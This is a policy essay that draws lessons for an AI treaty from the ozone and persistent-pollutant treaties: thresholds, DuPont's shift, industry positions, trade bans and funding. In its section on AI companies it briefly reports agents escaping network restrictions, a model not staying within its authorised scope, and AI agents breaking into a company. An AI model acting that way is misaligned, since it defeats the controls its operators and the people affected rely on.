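The four ozone figures leave out preparation time, which was seven years for Kigali. Slow preparation would also be a problem for capability thresholds. A study cited by the UN's scientific panel found that the length of software task AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, systems would reach a threshold set at eight times today's level in 12 to 21 months. The committee took 20 months just to adopt the risk profile for UV-328.

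Adjustment is therefore the only one of these procedures fast enough to copy, and it would still need a shorter notice period. The European Union already has a similar procedure, in which the European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by a legal act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months.

An AI treaty could go further and lower the threshold automatically, just as the 50 per cent CFC cut was to apply unless a large majority stopped it. If the parties divided the threshold by three every year, it would be 27 times lower after three years. That would be about five times too strict if the true improvement was 1.8-fold a year, and about five times too lax if it was 5.3-fold. Both errors are large, but a fixed threshold would be between 6 and 150 times too high. An expert committee could reduce the error by re-estimating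 the rate each year.

The voting rule would be harder to agree on. Governments accepted binding adjustments for CFCs partly because they knew that only the limits and weights for chemicals already on the list could change. An AI treaty could similarly limit the power to make adjustments, for example by letting the parties move a threshold by no more than a set factor each year. If the majority also had to represent half of the parties' computing power, as the 1987 rule required for consumption, the United States could probably block any change alone. That might persuade it to join, but it would also let the country with the most to restrain block tighter limits.

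The Stockholm Convention's screening criteria are a more useful precedent for an AI treaty than its timetable. Developers release new models too often for a committee to spend three years on each, but criteria can cover a whole class in advance. The convention already does this in a small way. Article 3 requires countries that assess new pesticides and industrial chemicals to aim to prevent the production of any that have the properties in Annex D, even if the convention does not list them.

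But an AI treaty would have to reverse the convention's default, under which a chemical stays legal until the parties list it. Any model above a compute threshold would be subject to controls until its developer showed that it lacked the dangerous capabilities. The AI Act has a version of this. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and regulators can designate a model below it after a warning from a scientific panel. Compute then works like the Annex D screen, as a quick first test of which models need a closer look, and the capability tests determine what happens to those models.

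Default listing would burden some harmless models, and developers would reasonably complain if the tests took months. It also doesn't settle what to do when testers can't tell whether a model is safe, which was also a problem for the conditional treaty proposal. But the controls would apply while testers worked on the answer, whereas UV-328 stayed on sale for almost five years after Switzerland proposed banning it.

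## Industry support and substitutes

The parties to the Montreal Protocol were able to tighten its limits quickly in part because CFC manufacturers had stopped opposing them. Only about 15 companies made CFCs, by one count that the Stimson Center cites, and the largest was DuPont of the United States. DuPont opposed controls for more than a decade, backed an international limit a year before governments signed the treaty, and announced six months after the signing that it would stop making CFCs. How much this reversal supports the hope that AI companies will back a treaty depends on why DuPont changed its position.

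### DuPont's opposition and the research it dropped

In 1985 DuPont had half of the American CFC market and 27 per cent of the world market, according to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998). CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, only 2 per cent of the company's revenue. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) puts the share at about 0.5 per cent for Hoechst, the largest German producer. A ban could close a division at either company without threatening the company itself.

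After Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they endangered health, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports a spokesman's warning that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. According to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's critical case study, the company's chairman told a trade magazine in 1975 that the theory was "a science fiction tale".

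Shoppers and retailers acted against CFC sprays before the federal government did. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other large brands followed. The federal ban on most CFC sprays came three years later. American CFC manufacturers were left with idle factories, and for more than a decade they couldn't raise their prices faster than inflation. European governments refused to copy the ban, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept their spray-can customers. DuPont learned that it could lose business to foreign competitors when only its own government regulated. Maxwell and Briscoe put the American makers' loss at about 20 per cent of the world market.

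DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s. It identified the refrigerant HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Smith estimates that DuPont spent $3–4 million a year on the search, while Falkner estimates about $70 million for the second half of the decade. These estimates differ widely, probably because they count different things.

DuPont stopped funding research on CFC substitutes around 1980. The National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from well over 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in further controls. Customers had no reason to pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal and cheap. DuPont continued its political work, and when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend controls beyond spray cans, it helped found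 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of makers and users, to oppose the proposal.

### Support for a limit in September 1986

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to work out what rising CFC production would do to the ozone layer. Sales were growing again because demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost sales for spray cans. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Meanwhile, EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

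Benedick told the Senate that the Alliance, by then about 500 companies, accepted international controls in September, three months before formal talks began. DuPont had waited for it to go first. In a statement sent with a letter of 26 September, DuPont said it still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels. But because scientists couldn't specify a safe rate of growth, it thought it "prudent to limit world-wide emissions". It backed a protocol to the Vienna Convention because "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It estimated that substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years if there were incentives, which neither customers nor regulators had provided so far.

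DuPont was supporting a ceiling on emissions, which is much weaker than a cut. Two months later, on 28 November, the US government adopted negotiating aims that began with a freeze and went on to reductions of up to 95 per cent, according to a document from the Reagan Library (2024). The EPA wanted to eliminate the chemicals within a decade, whereas DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years. The company eventually supported the 50 per cent cut agreed at Montreal, provided the text gave European competitors no advantage. Its support made the American negotiating position easier to maintain at home but didn't determine how ambitious that position was.

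European manufacturers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. They accepted a limit only at a level that left room for growth, and their governments largely took their side. Benedick recalls that company executives often sat on official delegations, and that the Americans once found an official European Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

### Nine days in March 1988

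In February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its promise from the 1970s and urged it to stop making CFCs. The chairman, Richard Heckert, answered early in March that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, and he and Steed immediately recommended that DuPont curtail production. On 24 March DuPont announced that it aimed to phase out the most damaging CFCs completely (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, Los Angeles Times, 1988).

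The company set no date, though it hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. It denied that the senators' letter had influenced the decision. But when its officials called on several senators that day to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

Falkner thinks this announcement did more than any scientific or political event to make elimination a realistic subject for negotiation. Other companies and governments had argued that some uses of CFCs were essential, but now the leading producer was planning for the end of CFCs. In December 1988 Hoechst also accepted an eventual phase-out, and the following April it set a target of 1995. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. By the time the parties met in London in 1990, the dispute was over when to eliminate CFCs.

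### Which explanation fits the dates

According to Smith, DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, four decades too early to fit the popular story that the company wanted a ban because they were about to expire. Company officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part.

Profit from substitutes is a better explanation, and the one Maxwell and Briscoe stress most. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with thin margins. The industry expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill and capital to make them. At five times the price, a company could sell two-fifths of its former volume and still double its revenue. Most users could absorb the increase because refrigerant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost, but the new market depended on regulation.

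DuPont did little to pursue profit from substitutes before the treaty, which weakens the case that profit was the main cause of its support. According to Smith, its spending on substitutes, relative to sales, stayed below half the company's average for research until 1988. Benedick also places the race for substitutes after the signing. A company pushing for a treaty to capture a new market would probably have prepared for that market sooner. The prospect of profit made controls tolerable for DuPont, but it had existed since the 1970s and can't explain why the company changed its position in 1986.

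Fear of American rules that would not bind foreign competitors explains industry's support in 1986 much better. DuPont had lost business that way once, and its staff expected it to happen again. Officials in Washington also took the threat seriously. In a 1987 memo held by the National Security Archive, they warned of "undesirable unilateral regulation" if the United States gave up its leading role in the talks. In another paper, the U.S. Department of State asked whether Congress and environmental groups would force mandatory American cuts if the protocol did not include them.

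The new science best explains DuPont's March 1988 announcement, because little else changed in the three weeks after Heckert's refusal. Falkner objects that the Trends Panel's report did not dictate policy, and that DuPont could have defended the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise, as most CFC users continued to do. His objection shows that the findings alone weren't enough. DuPont had also made a public promise that depended on this kind of evidence, and one of its vice-presidents argued that another producer would take the credit if DuPont waited. Fear of lawsuits may have added to the pressure, but the timing provides no separate evidence of that.

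The order of events therefore supports a combination of causes. The threat of national regulation led DuPont to favour an international limit, and evidence of actual damage later led it to favour elimination. Chemists had identified substitutes years earlier, which made both decisions affordable, and the treaty then gave companies a reason to develop them.

### What the substitutes did to the market

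After governments signed the Montreal Protocol, DuPont committed more than $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Thirteen rival producers began to pool their toxicity and environmental tests. Falkner calls the companies' influence in these years "technological power". Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they depended on companies to tell them how fast a phase-out could go.

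The companies that used CFCs also had some of this power, and they often used it in ways the chemical makers disliked. Electronics firms had insisted they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and chemical firms warned that it would be especially hard to replace. Within a few years, manufacturers such as AT&T and Nortel had switched to other cleaning methods or redesigned the process so the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical companies' replacement. DuPont lost much of the market it had expected to keep.

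Refrigeration companies waited for a chemical that would work in much the same equipment. They got HCFCs, which still damage ozone somewhat, and HFCs, and the parties later had to control both. Car makers waited so long that the US government asked DuPont to make CFCs for an extra year so that drivers could keep their air conditioners running.

### Few defenders, then many

The original 12 persistent pollutants had far fewer commercial defenders than CFCs. Nobody sells dioxins and furans, and the pesticides were decades old and had lost most of their markets in rich countries. The large manufacturers had therefore moved on to newer, more profitable products. Velsicol, the American maker of chlordane and heptachlor, ended production in 1997, the year UNEP issued the mandate for the Stockholm talks. The most effective advocates for DDT were public health experts. Chemical companies could support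 the convention at little cost and focus on how hard it would be to add more chemicals.

Resistance grew when governments proposed listing chemicals that companies still sold. The European Union nominated the insecticide endosulfan in 2007. India, the largest producer, fought the proposal, and when the parties listed endosulfan in 2011, they exempted its use against specific pests on specific crops. In 2025 they listed chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that farmers still used widely, again with exemptions. Producers have a strong incentive to claim that users lack alternatives, but some users do lack them, so an exemption alone isn't proof of lobbying.

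PFOS, a stain repellent and industrial chemical, is a closer parallel to DuPont's case. Its main producer, the American company 3M, announced in 2000 that it would stop making the chemical. The parties listed PFOS in 2009, but they only restricted it and still permitted many uses. Chip makers, metal platers and users of firefighting foam still wanted it, and other factories could supply them. A leading producer's withdrawal helps a treaty much less when customers still need the product.

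### What AI companies say and what they have given up

Several AI developers now ask for rules. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other developers. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, posted "Dario is right".

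Company employees took up the same theme in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Steed and McFarland persuaded their managers at DuPont twice, which suggests that staff opinion can matter. But Steed and McFarland could calculate how much ozone a given level of production would destroy. AI researchers have no comparable calculation of what pace would be safe, which makes it easier for managers to agree with their staff in general and change little.

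Meta and Nvidia oppose an industry-wide slowdown. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg implied that one was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. Nvidia sells chips to most large developers, so it would lose sales if they trained less, in addition to the sales it already loses to export controls.

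All of these companies nevertheless signed the White House accord of 29 September, along with Google and President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Companies that disagree about whether to slow down all signed it, which suggests that it requires little of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta have not.

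Some developers have also slowed their own work, even though delaying their best products loses them revenue and gives competitors time to catch up. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. After one of its agents got around network restrictions on 20 September, the company paused most other work in which its most capable models use software tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

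These costs are better evidence of the companies' intentions than the essays are, but they are not evidence that the companies would accept a treaty. Each company acted after trouble with its own systems and decided for itself when to resume. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, so a developer might hold it back for commercial reasons alone.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. DuPont's promise to stop, made in the 1970s, was vague, but it was still on the record when senators used it 13 years later.

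### Whether frontier AI has a substitute

The strongest reason to doubt that AI companies will follow DuPont is that they have nothing else to sell. CFCs cool a refrigerator because of how they evaporate and condense, but they destroy ozone because they contain chlorine, so chemists could develop refrigerants that worked the same way without it. With frontier AI, the capability that customers pay for is often the dangerous one. A system that helps a bank find and repair flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. CFCs were also 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, while AI models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

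This argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, where the same skill serves both purposes, and weaker for loss of control. Customers want an agent to do the work, and they gain nothing when it breaks out of its restrictions or hides what it has done. A system with the same skills that reliably stayed within its instructions would be a full substitute, and many customers would prefer it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that unreliable behaviour can already keep a product off the market.

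Developers still lack reliable methods for building such a system. In 1986 DuPont could name substitute compounds, list the toxicity tests they still had to pass, and estimate that the work would take five years. An AI developer can't give a similar estimate. A treaty could still make the research more profitable by barring systems that developers can't show are under control. The Montreal Protocol worked this way, but it relied on companies finishing work that chemists had already begun, rather than on a new discovery.

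Specialised AI is another possible substitute for frontier AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists and can't plan a cyberattack. Governments could restrict the most general systems and let companies sell tools for medicine, weather forecasting or engineering. The electronics firms' experience is encouraging because they stopped looking for another solvent like CFC-113 and asked what the cleaning was for. However, narrow systems aren't always safe. For example, a tool that designs biological molecules might help someone design a harmful one. Developers are also investing in general systems because they expect one product to do many kinds of office work, and specialised tools would earn them less. Specialised AI would replace frontier AI in some uses, as hydrocarbons replaced CFCs in spray cans, but probably not in the uses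 that investors value most.

The third reply is that a company without a substitute can still want a treaty if it binds competitors too. DuPont's 1986 statement and Anthropic's decision to make pauses depend on its lead both fit this reasoning. If every developer had to slow down at once, none would fall behind the others. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the alliance between environmentalists and DuPont as one of "the green and the greedy", and advise campaigners to look for companies that stand to gain from rules. The leading AI developers might gain, since they can afford auditors and safety teams that smaller competitors can't. Smaller companies may therefore suspect them of seeking rules to protect their position.

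Leading AI companies are more likely to support testing, reporting and security requirements than a ban like the ones in the draft treaties. A testing requirement could strengthen a market leader, but a cap on capabilities would stop it from selling its next model, and competitors could use the time to catch up. DuPont expected to stay ahead after CFCs because it was better than most at developing new chemicals, but an AI developer held at a fixed capability would have to compete on price with everyone else who reached it.

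OpenAI has asked for national rules, whereas DuPont asked for an international limit because it feared national ones. Timing may explain the difference. DuPont became interested in a treaty only after it had lost customers because of national rules and expected more rules to follow. American AI companies have not yet had that experience, since the accord they signed in September is voluntary. If Congress imposed costly requirements on them, they would have a much stronger reason to want the same requirements for developers in China.

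## Why countries join: national gains, trade bans and funding

Companies can ask for a treaty, but governments decide whether to join, and each will want to know what its own country gains. In the ozone talks, it was unusually clear what the United States would gain. Many other countries expected to gain less, and negotiators won them over by offering money and extra time to comply, and by banning trade with countries that stayed out.

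### What the United States expected to gain

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States backed the ozone treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change because the ozone treaty looked like a very good bargain for Americans and Kyoto looked like a bad one. He uses the EPA's estimates from the late 1980s for the ozone treaty, as reported by the economist Scott Barrett, and estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

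| Effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Cost | Benefit if all parties comply | Net | Benefit if the US acts alone | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | 21 | 3,575 | +3,554 | 1,373 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) | 325 | 12 | −313 | 0 | −325 |

Most of the benefits of protecting the ozone layer are to health. The EPA projected that, without controls, skin cancer would kill more than five million Americans by 2165 and there would be more than 25 million cases of cataracts. A 50 per cent cut in CFCs would reduce those figures to about 200,000 deaths and two million cases.

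A forecast that runs to 2165 depends heavily on its assumptions. The EPA used a low discount rate, which gives a lot of weight to people not yet born, and it may have wanted the treaty to look good. But the benefits of acting alone would still have exceeded the cost even if the EPA had overstated them sixtyfold.

If the United States had acted alone, it would mainly have delayed the damage. The EPA expected the ozone layer to be 15.7 per cent thinner by 2050 with no controls anywhere, 10.4 per cent thinner with American cuts alone, and 1.9 per cent thinner with the treaty. By 2100, growth in other countries would have cancelled nearly all the effect of the American cuts, leaving a loss of 49 per cent instead of 50. The United States therefore had good reason to cut its own CFCs and even better reason to get everyone else to do the same, since their participation was worth another $2.2 trillion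 to it.

The people who made the decision saw these calculations. While Reagan's officials were arguing over controls in 1987, the president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, whether it used the industry's cost figures or the EPA's. Benedick, whom Sunstein quotes, called the study a major break in the dispute.

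### The contrast with Kyoto

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the United States would have had to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the whole agreement would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because developing countries had no emission limits. The cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Even the lowest figure was more than seven times the expected benefit.

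Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, replied that cost–benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change or to ratifying Kyoto. He may well be right about what the United States should have done, since estimates of climate damage vary enormously and Kyoto's supporters saw it as a first step towards something larger. But Sunstein is explaining what American politicians did, which depended only on what they believed. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that would seriously harm the economy or leave developing countries without commitments over the same period. Yet it had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which also gave developing countries later deadlines, so senators evidently tolerated unequal deadlines when the treaty cost little.

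Other governments joined Kyoto partly because it required little of them. Russia had to keep its emissions within their 1990 level, but they had already fallen by 30 per cent as its economy shrank. Germany accepted a cut of 8 per cent when the collapse of East German industry had already reduced its emissions by 10 per cent. Barrett (2009) notes in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that Kyoto had problems with participation and compliance among the countries that had to make significant cuts.

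### Why only a few countries would cooperate

Unlike the United States on ozone, most countries facing a shared problem pay the full cost of their own cuts and receive only a small part of the benefit. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that a treaty can achieve little in this situation when no outside authority can enforce it. A group of member countries is stable only if no member would be better off leaving and no outsider would be better off joining.

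Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone loses 2.5, so none does. If all 100 cut, each gains 100 − 3.5 = 96.5.

Suppose some of these countries form a group that does whatever is best for its members together. With three members, each cut would bring the group a combined gain of 3, which is less than the cost of 3.5, so none would cut. With four members, each cut is worth 4 to the group, so all four cut and each gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop cutting and the leaver would gain nothing, so it stays. A group of five is unstable because each member would gain 1.5 by staying but 4 by leaving, since the remaining four would keep cutting. The stable group therefore has only four members, and the other 96 countries each gain 4 without cutting.

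A trade ban can change this. Suppose an outsider loses 0.1 for each party that stops trading with it. For each case, the table shows what one more country would gain by joining if every party cuts.

| Countries already in the treaty | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out, no trade ban | Gain from staying out, with a trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 25 | 22.5 |
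| 50 | 47.5 | 50 | 45 |
| 99 | 96.5 | 99 | 89.1 |

Without the trade ban, a country is always better off by 2.5 if it stays out. With the ban, it is indifferent when 25 others have joined and better off joining when more have. Once all 100 countries have joined, none wants to leave, and the parties never have to stop trading with anyone.

A ban also reduces trade for the countries that impose it. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on Barrett's later work, accounts for this lost trade. If a party also loses 0.1 for every country still outside, the tipping point rises from 25 to 62. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a shared problem creates, at best, a coordination game. Universal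 membership would then be stable, but so would failure if every country expected it. Requiring a minimum number of ratifications before the treaty takes effect helps because no country has to start a trade ban with only a few partners.

The model leaves out differences between countries in size, in what they gain and in what they sell. It also leaves out partial cuts and repeated dealings between countries. On the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times its costs by acting alone, so it would have cut CFCs without any treaty. The model fits the countries that had to be persuaded to join, and the trade ban and the funding were aimed at them.

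### The ban on trade with non-parties

Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-parties, and rich countries had to count any such exports as their own consumption. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced these export rules with a ban on exports to non-parties for all parties that ratified it.

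The parties also agreed to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, and drew up a list that included refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. They considered extending the ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC-113. Experts judged this impractical, according to Barrett, and the parties never adopted it.

A non-party without its own CFC factories would thus lose its supply, and one with factories would lose most of its customers. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the trade rules kept companies from moving to a non-party and selling back to the parties. Barrett thinks this made the threat of a trade ban believable. Governments are often reluctant to impose sanctions that hurt their own traders, but here they wanted to stop foreign factories from taking over the business that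 their own factories had given up.

The ban restricted only the parties' own trade, so it did not break the rule that a treaty can't bind countries outside it. Whether it complied with trade law was less clear. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids most discrimination among its members, but Article XX allows measures that are necessary to protect health or that relate to conserving exhaustible natural resources, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A legal expert from GATT's secretariat advised the ozone negotiators that their ban could qualify. The negotiators also exempted any non-party that the parties found to be obeying the controls and reporting its data, which made the ban harder to attack as arbitrary. No government has challenged it in a trade dispute.

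Barrett writes that the parties never needed to impose the trade restrictions because the threat alone was enough. But the restrictions would also have gone unused if the threat had been unnecessary, so particular cases are better evidence. Taiwan could not join because most governments don't recognise it as a state, so it had no access to the treaty's funding. It adopted the controls anyway, largely to protect its exports. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances worldwide, joined in 1992, before the export restrictions took effect. It was richer than most developing countries, so funding probably mattered less to it than access to export markets. For poorer countries, the threat of a ban and the offer of money arrived at almost the same time, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

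### More time, and someone else's money

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 per cent of its CFCs, as Sunstein recounts. They also had less to gain, since skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin.

The treaty could not have worked for long without China and India. The ten-year delay applied to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. China and India used far less than that, but together they had nearly 1.9 billion people. If both had increased their use to the limit, they would have used about 560,000 tonnes a year, half of what the world used in 1986.

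A delay only postponed the cost of switching to substitutes. In London in June 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries. For example, if a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to switch coolants, the fund can pay for it. Donors divide the bill according to the scale that sets their UN dues. A committee with equal numbers of members from rich and developing countries decides what to finance, so neither group can control the money alone.

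The fund began with $160 million for its first three years, plus up to $80 million more when China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The American government at first opposed a new fund because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. Its share was about $60 million of the full $240 million, a tiny fraction of the $2.2 trillion the EPA expected Americans to gain from other countries' participation. By 2009 donors had paid in more than $2.5 billion, according to Barrett, and for 2024–2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $965 million.

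In the model with 100 countries, a country that joins loses 2.5 but gives the other 99 countries a benefit of 1 each. They could compensate it fully by paying about 0.025 each. Full compensation only makes a country indifferent between joining and staying out, but the trade ban gives it a reason to join by making staying out worse. Barrett argues that payments and the ban also belong together politically, because poor countries could accept the threat of a ban as fair once rich countries had offered to pay. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, likewise count equity among the three principles behind the treaty's success. The treaty already had 170 parties by the time DeSombre wrote *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*.

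### Weaker incentives at Stockholm

The Stockholm Convention also promises to cover developing countries' agreed incremental costs, but through the Global Environment Facility, which serves several other treaties. The facility set aside about $800 million for all its work on chemicals and waste in 2022–2026. The parties to the convention can give the facility guidance, but its own council approves the spending. Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that the funding in both chemical treaties supports countries already taking agreed action.

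The Stockholm Convention has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's Article 4. A party may export a listed chemical to a non-party for a permitted use if the non-party certifies each year that it will limit releases and manage the waste safely. The convention doesn't ban imports of products from non-parties either. American companies therefore lose very little from the United States not having ratified it.

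The Stockholm Convention has about 186 parties despite lacking a strong trade ban, partly because countries can register exemptions or decline new listings. Barrett warns about the same pattern in the Kyoto Protocol, where light obligations made it easy to attract members.

### Would the United States or China gain by restraint alone?

Neither government appears to have published an estimate for AI like the EPA's for ozone, and whether a country would gain by acting alone depends on the kind of restraint. Better security and testing would probably benefit a country even if no other country adopted them. In July an American developer's AI agents broke into an American company, so American rules on containment would have protected Americans first. A cap on capabilities is closer to Kyoto, because the country adopting it would give up large economic and military benefits while its rival carried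 on.

How the two governments judge a cap depends on how dangerous they think the next systems are. Suppose that building one is worth 10 to a country but adds a probability p of a disaster in which each of the two countries loses 200. A country that counts only its own losses will build whenever 10 is more than 200p, which means whenever p is below 5 per cent. But the expected loss to the two countries together is 400p, so they would do better to stop whenever p is above 2.5 per cent. Between 2.5 and 5 per cent, each country builds, although both would be better off if neither did.

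Rivalry makes the problem worse. If a country also loses 10 when only its rival builds, it will match the rival at any risk below 10 per cent. Between 5 and 10 per cent, each country would stop if it were sure the other had stopped, so an agreement might hold without any penalty if each could verify that the other was complying. Above 10 per cent, each would stop whatever the other did. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the lack of any reliable estimate of the risk is a diplomatic problem as well as a scientific one, since two governments that put the risk at 1 per cent and 7 per cent would disagree about whether they needed a treaty.

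A lead reduces what a country loses by waiting. A country eight months ahead can pause alone for six and still be two months ahead, but one three months ahead would end up three months behind. The follower would like the leader to pause alone, and may think a joint pause would make its disadvantage permanent. A large American lead would thus make it easier for the United States to pause but make a treaty less attractive to China. If the two were level, neither would have a lead to protect, but whichever paused first would fall behind.

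In climate talks, governments have tried to solve this kind of problem with conditional offers. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 30 per cent if other rich countries did the same. Barrett says such offers have not worked because countries couldn't enforce them or agree on what counted as an equal effort. Measuring cuts from 1990, for example, suited the European Union, whose eastern members had closed much of their heavy industry since then. The United States and China would have a similar argument over how to limit AI. A freeze on the number of AI chips would favour whichever country already had more of them, while a limit on the computation used in each training run would favour whichever had more efficient training methods.

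### Compute for countries that have little

Developing countries have less to give up in an AI treaty than they had under the Montreal Protocol, because few of them host companies that train frontier models. They would have no factories to convert, so there would be no incremental costs to repay. They want access to the technology. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, advises India to join any open framework but to make its support for oversight conditional on fair access to computing power and models. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. According to allAfrica, he said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

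In return, these countries could promise not to host training runs that the treaty forbids elsewhere, and to open their data centres to inspection. Those promises would be worth paying for before the data centres exist. A ten-year exemption like the Montreal Protocol's would be dangerous, because a company could ship chips to an exempt country and build a large data centre there within a couple of years. A safer version would give poorer countries more time to meet reporting and testing rules but apply any limit on frontier training to all countries at once.

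Giving 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to each of 100 countries would cost $3.1 billion, before buildings and electricity, at the price of about $31,000 per chip implied by the If Anyone Builds It draft. That is modest by the industry's standards, but about three times the ozone fund's latest three-year budget. If each chip achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, a national centre of that size would need about ten months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and eight years for one of 10²⁶. It could run existing models for hospitals and schools and test them in local languages, but it would be far too small to train frontier models. As training becomes more efficient, though, the same chips could produce more capable models, so donors might prefer to offer time on computers that they can monitor and switch off. Recipients would probably object to depending on a switch controlled abroad, and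 Mottley wants a switch of her own.

### Chips and markets as leverage

Since 2022 the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the limits again in November. A country could escape the ozone trade ban in Article 4 by joining the treaty or obeying the same rules, but China can't get the chip controls lifted by adopting any particular safety measure. The controls are meant to keep China behind, and they give its government no reason to restrain its developers.

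American officials could let Chinese companies buy more chips for data centres that inspectors can visit, and cut off supplies if China broke its promises. Critics would object that the chips would strengthen a military rival, and Congress would need a lot of persuading. China might also refuse to rely on American supplies that a later president could stop, and keep investing in its own chip industry.

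A group of American partners could apply similar pressure to other countries. On 15 November the State Department announced that ten countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to VOA (2026), they are the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all members of the American-led Pax Silica initiative. They promise to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

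*Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, describes Nordhaus's proposal that countries in a climate agreement give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get. Pax Silica resembles this proposal. The Gulf states want American chips for large data centres, so the group could require safety testing or limits on training as a condition of supply, though it currently sets no such condition. Any full embargo would need the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of those chips, but neither is among the ten signatories.

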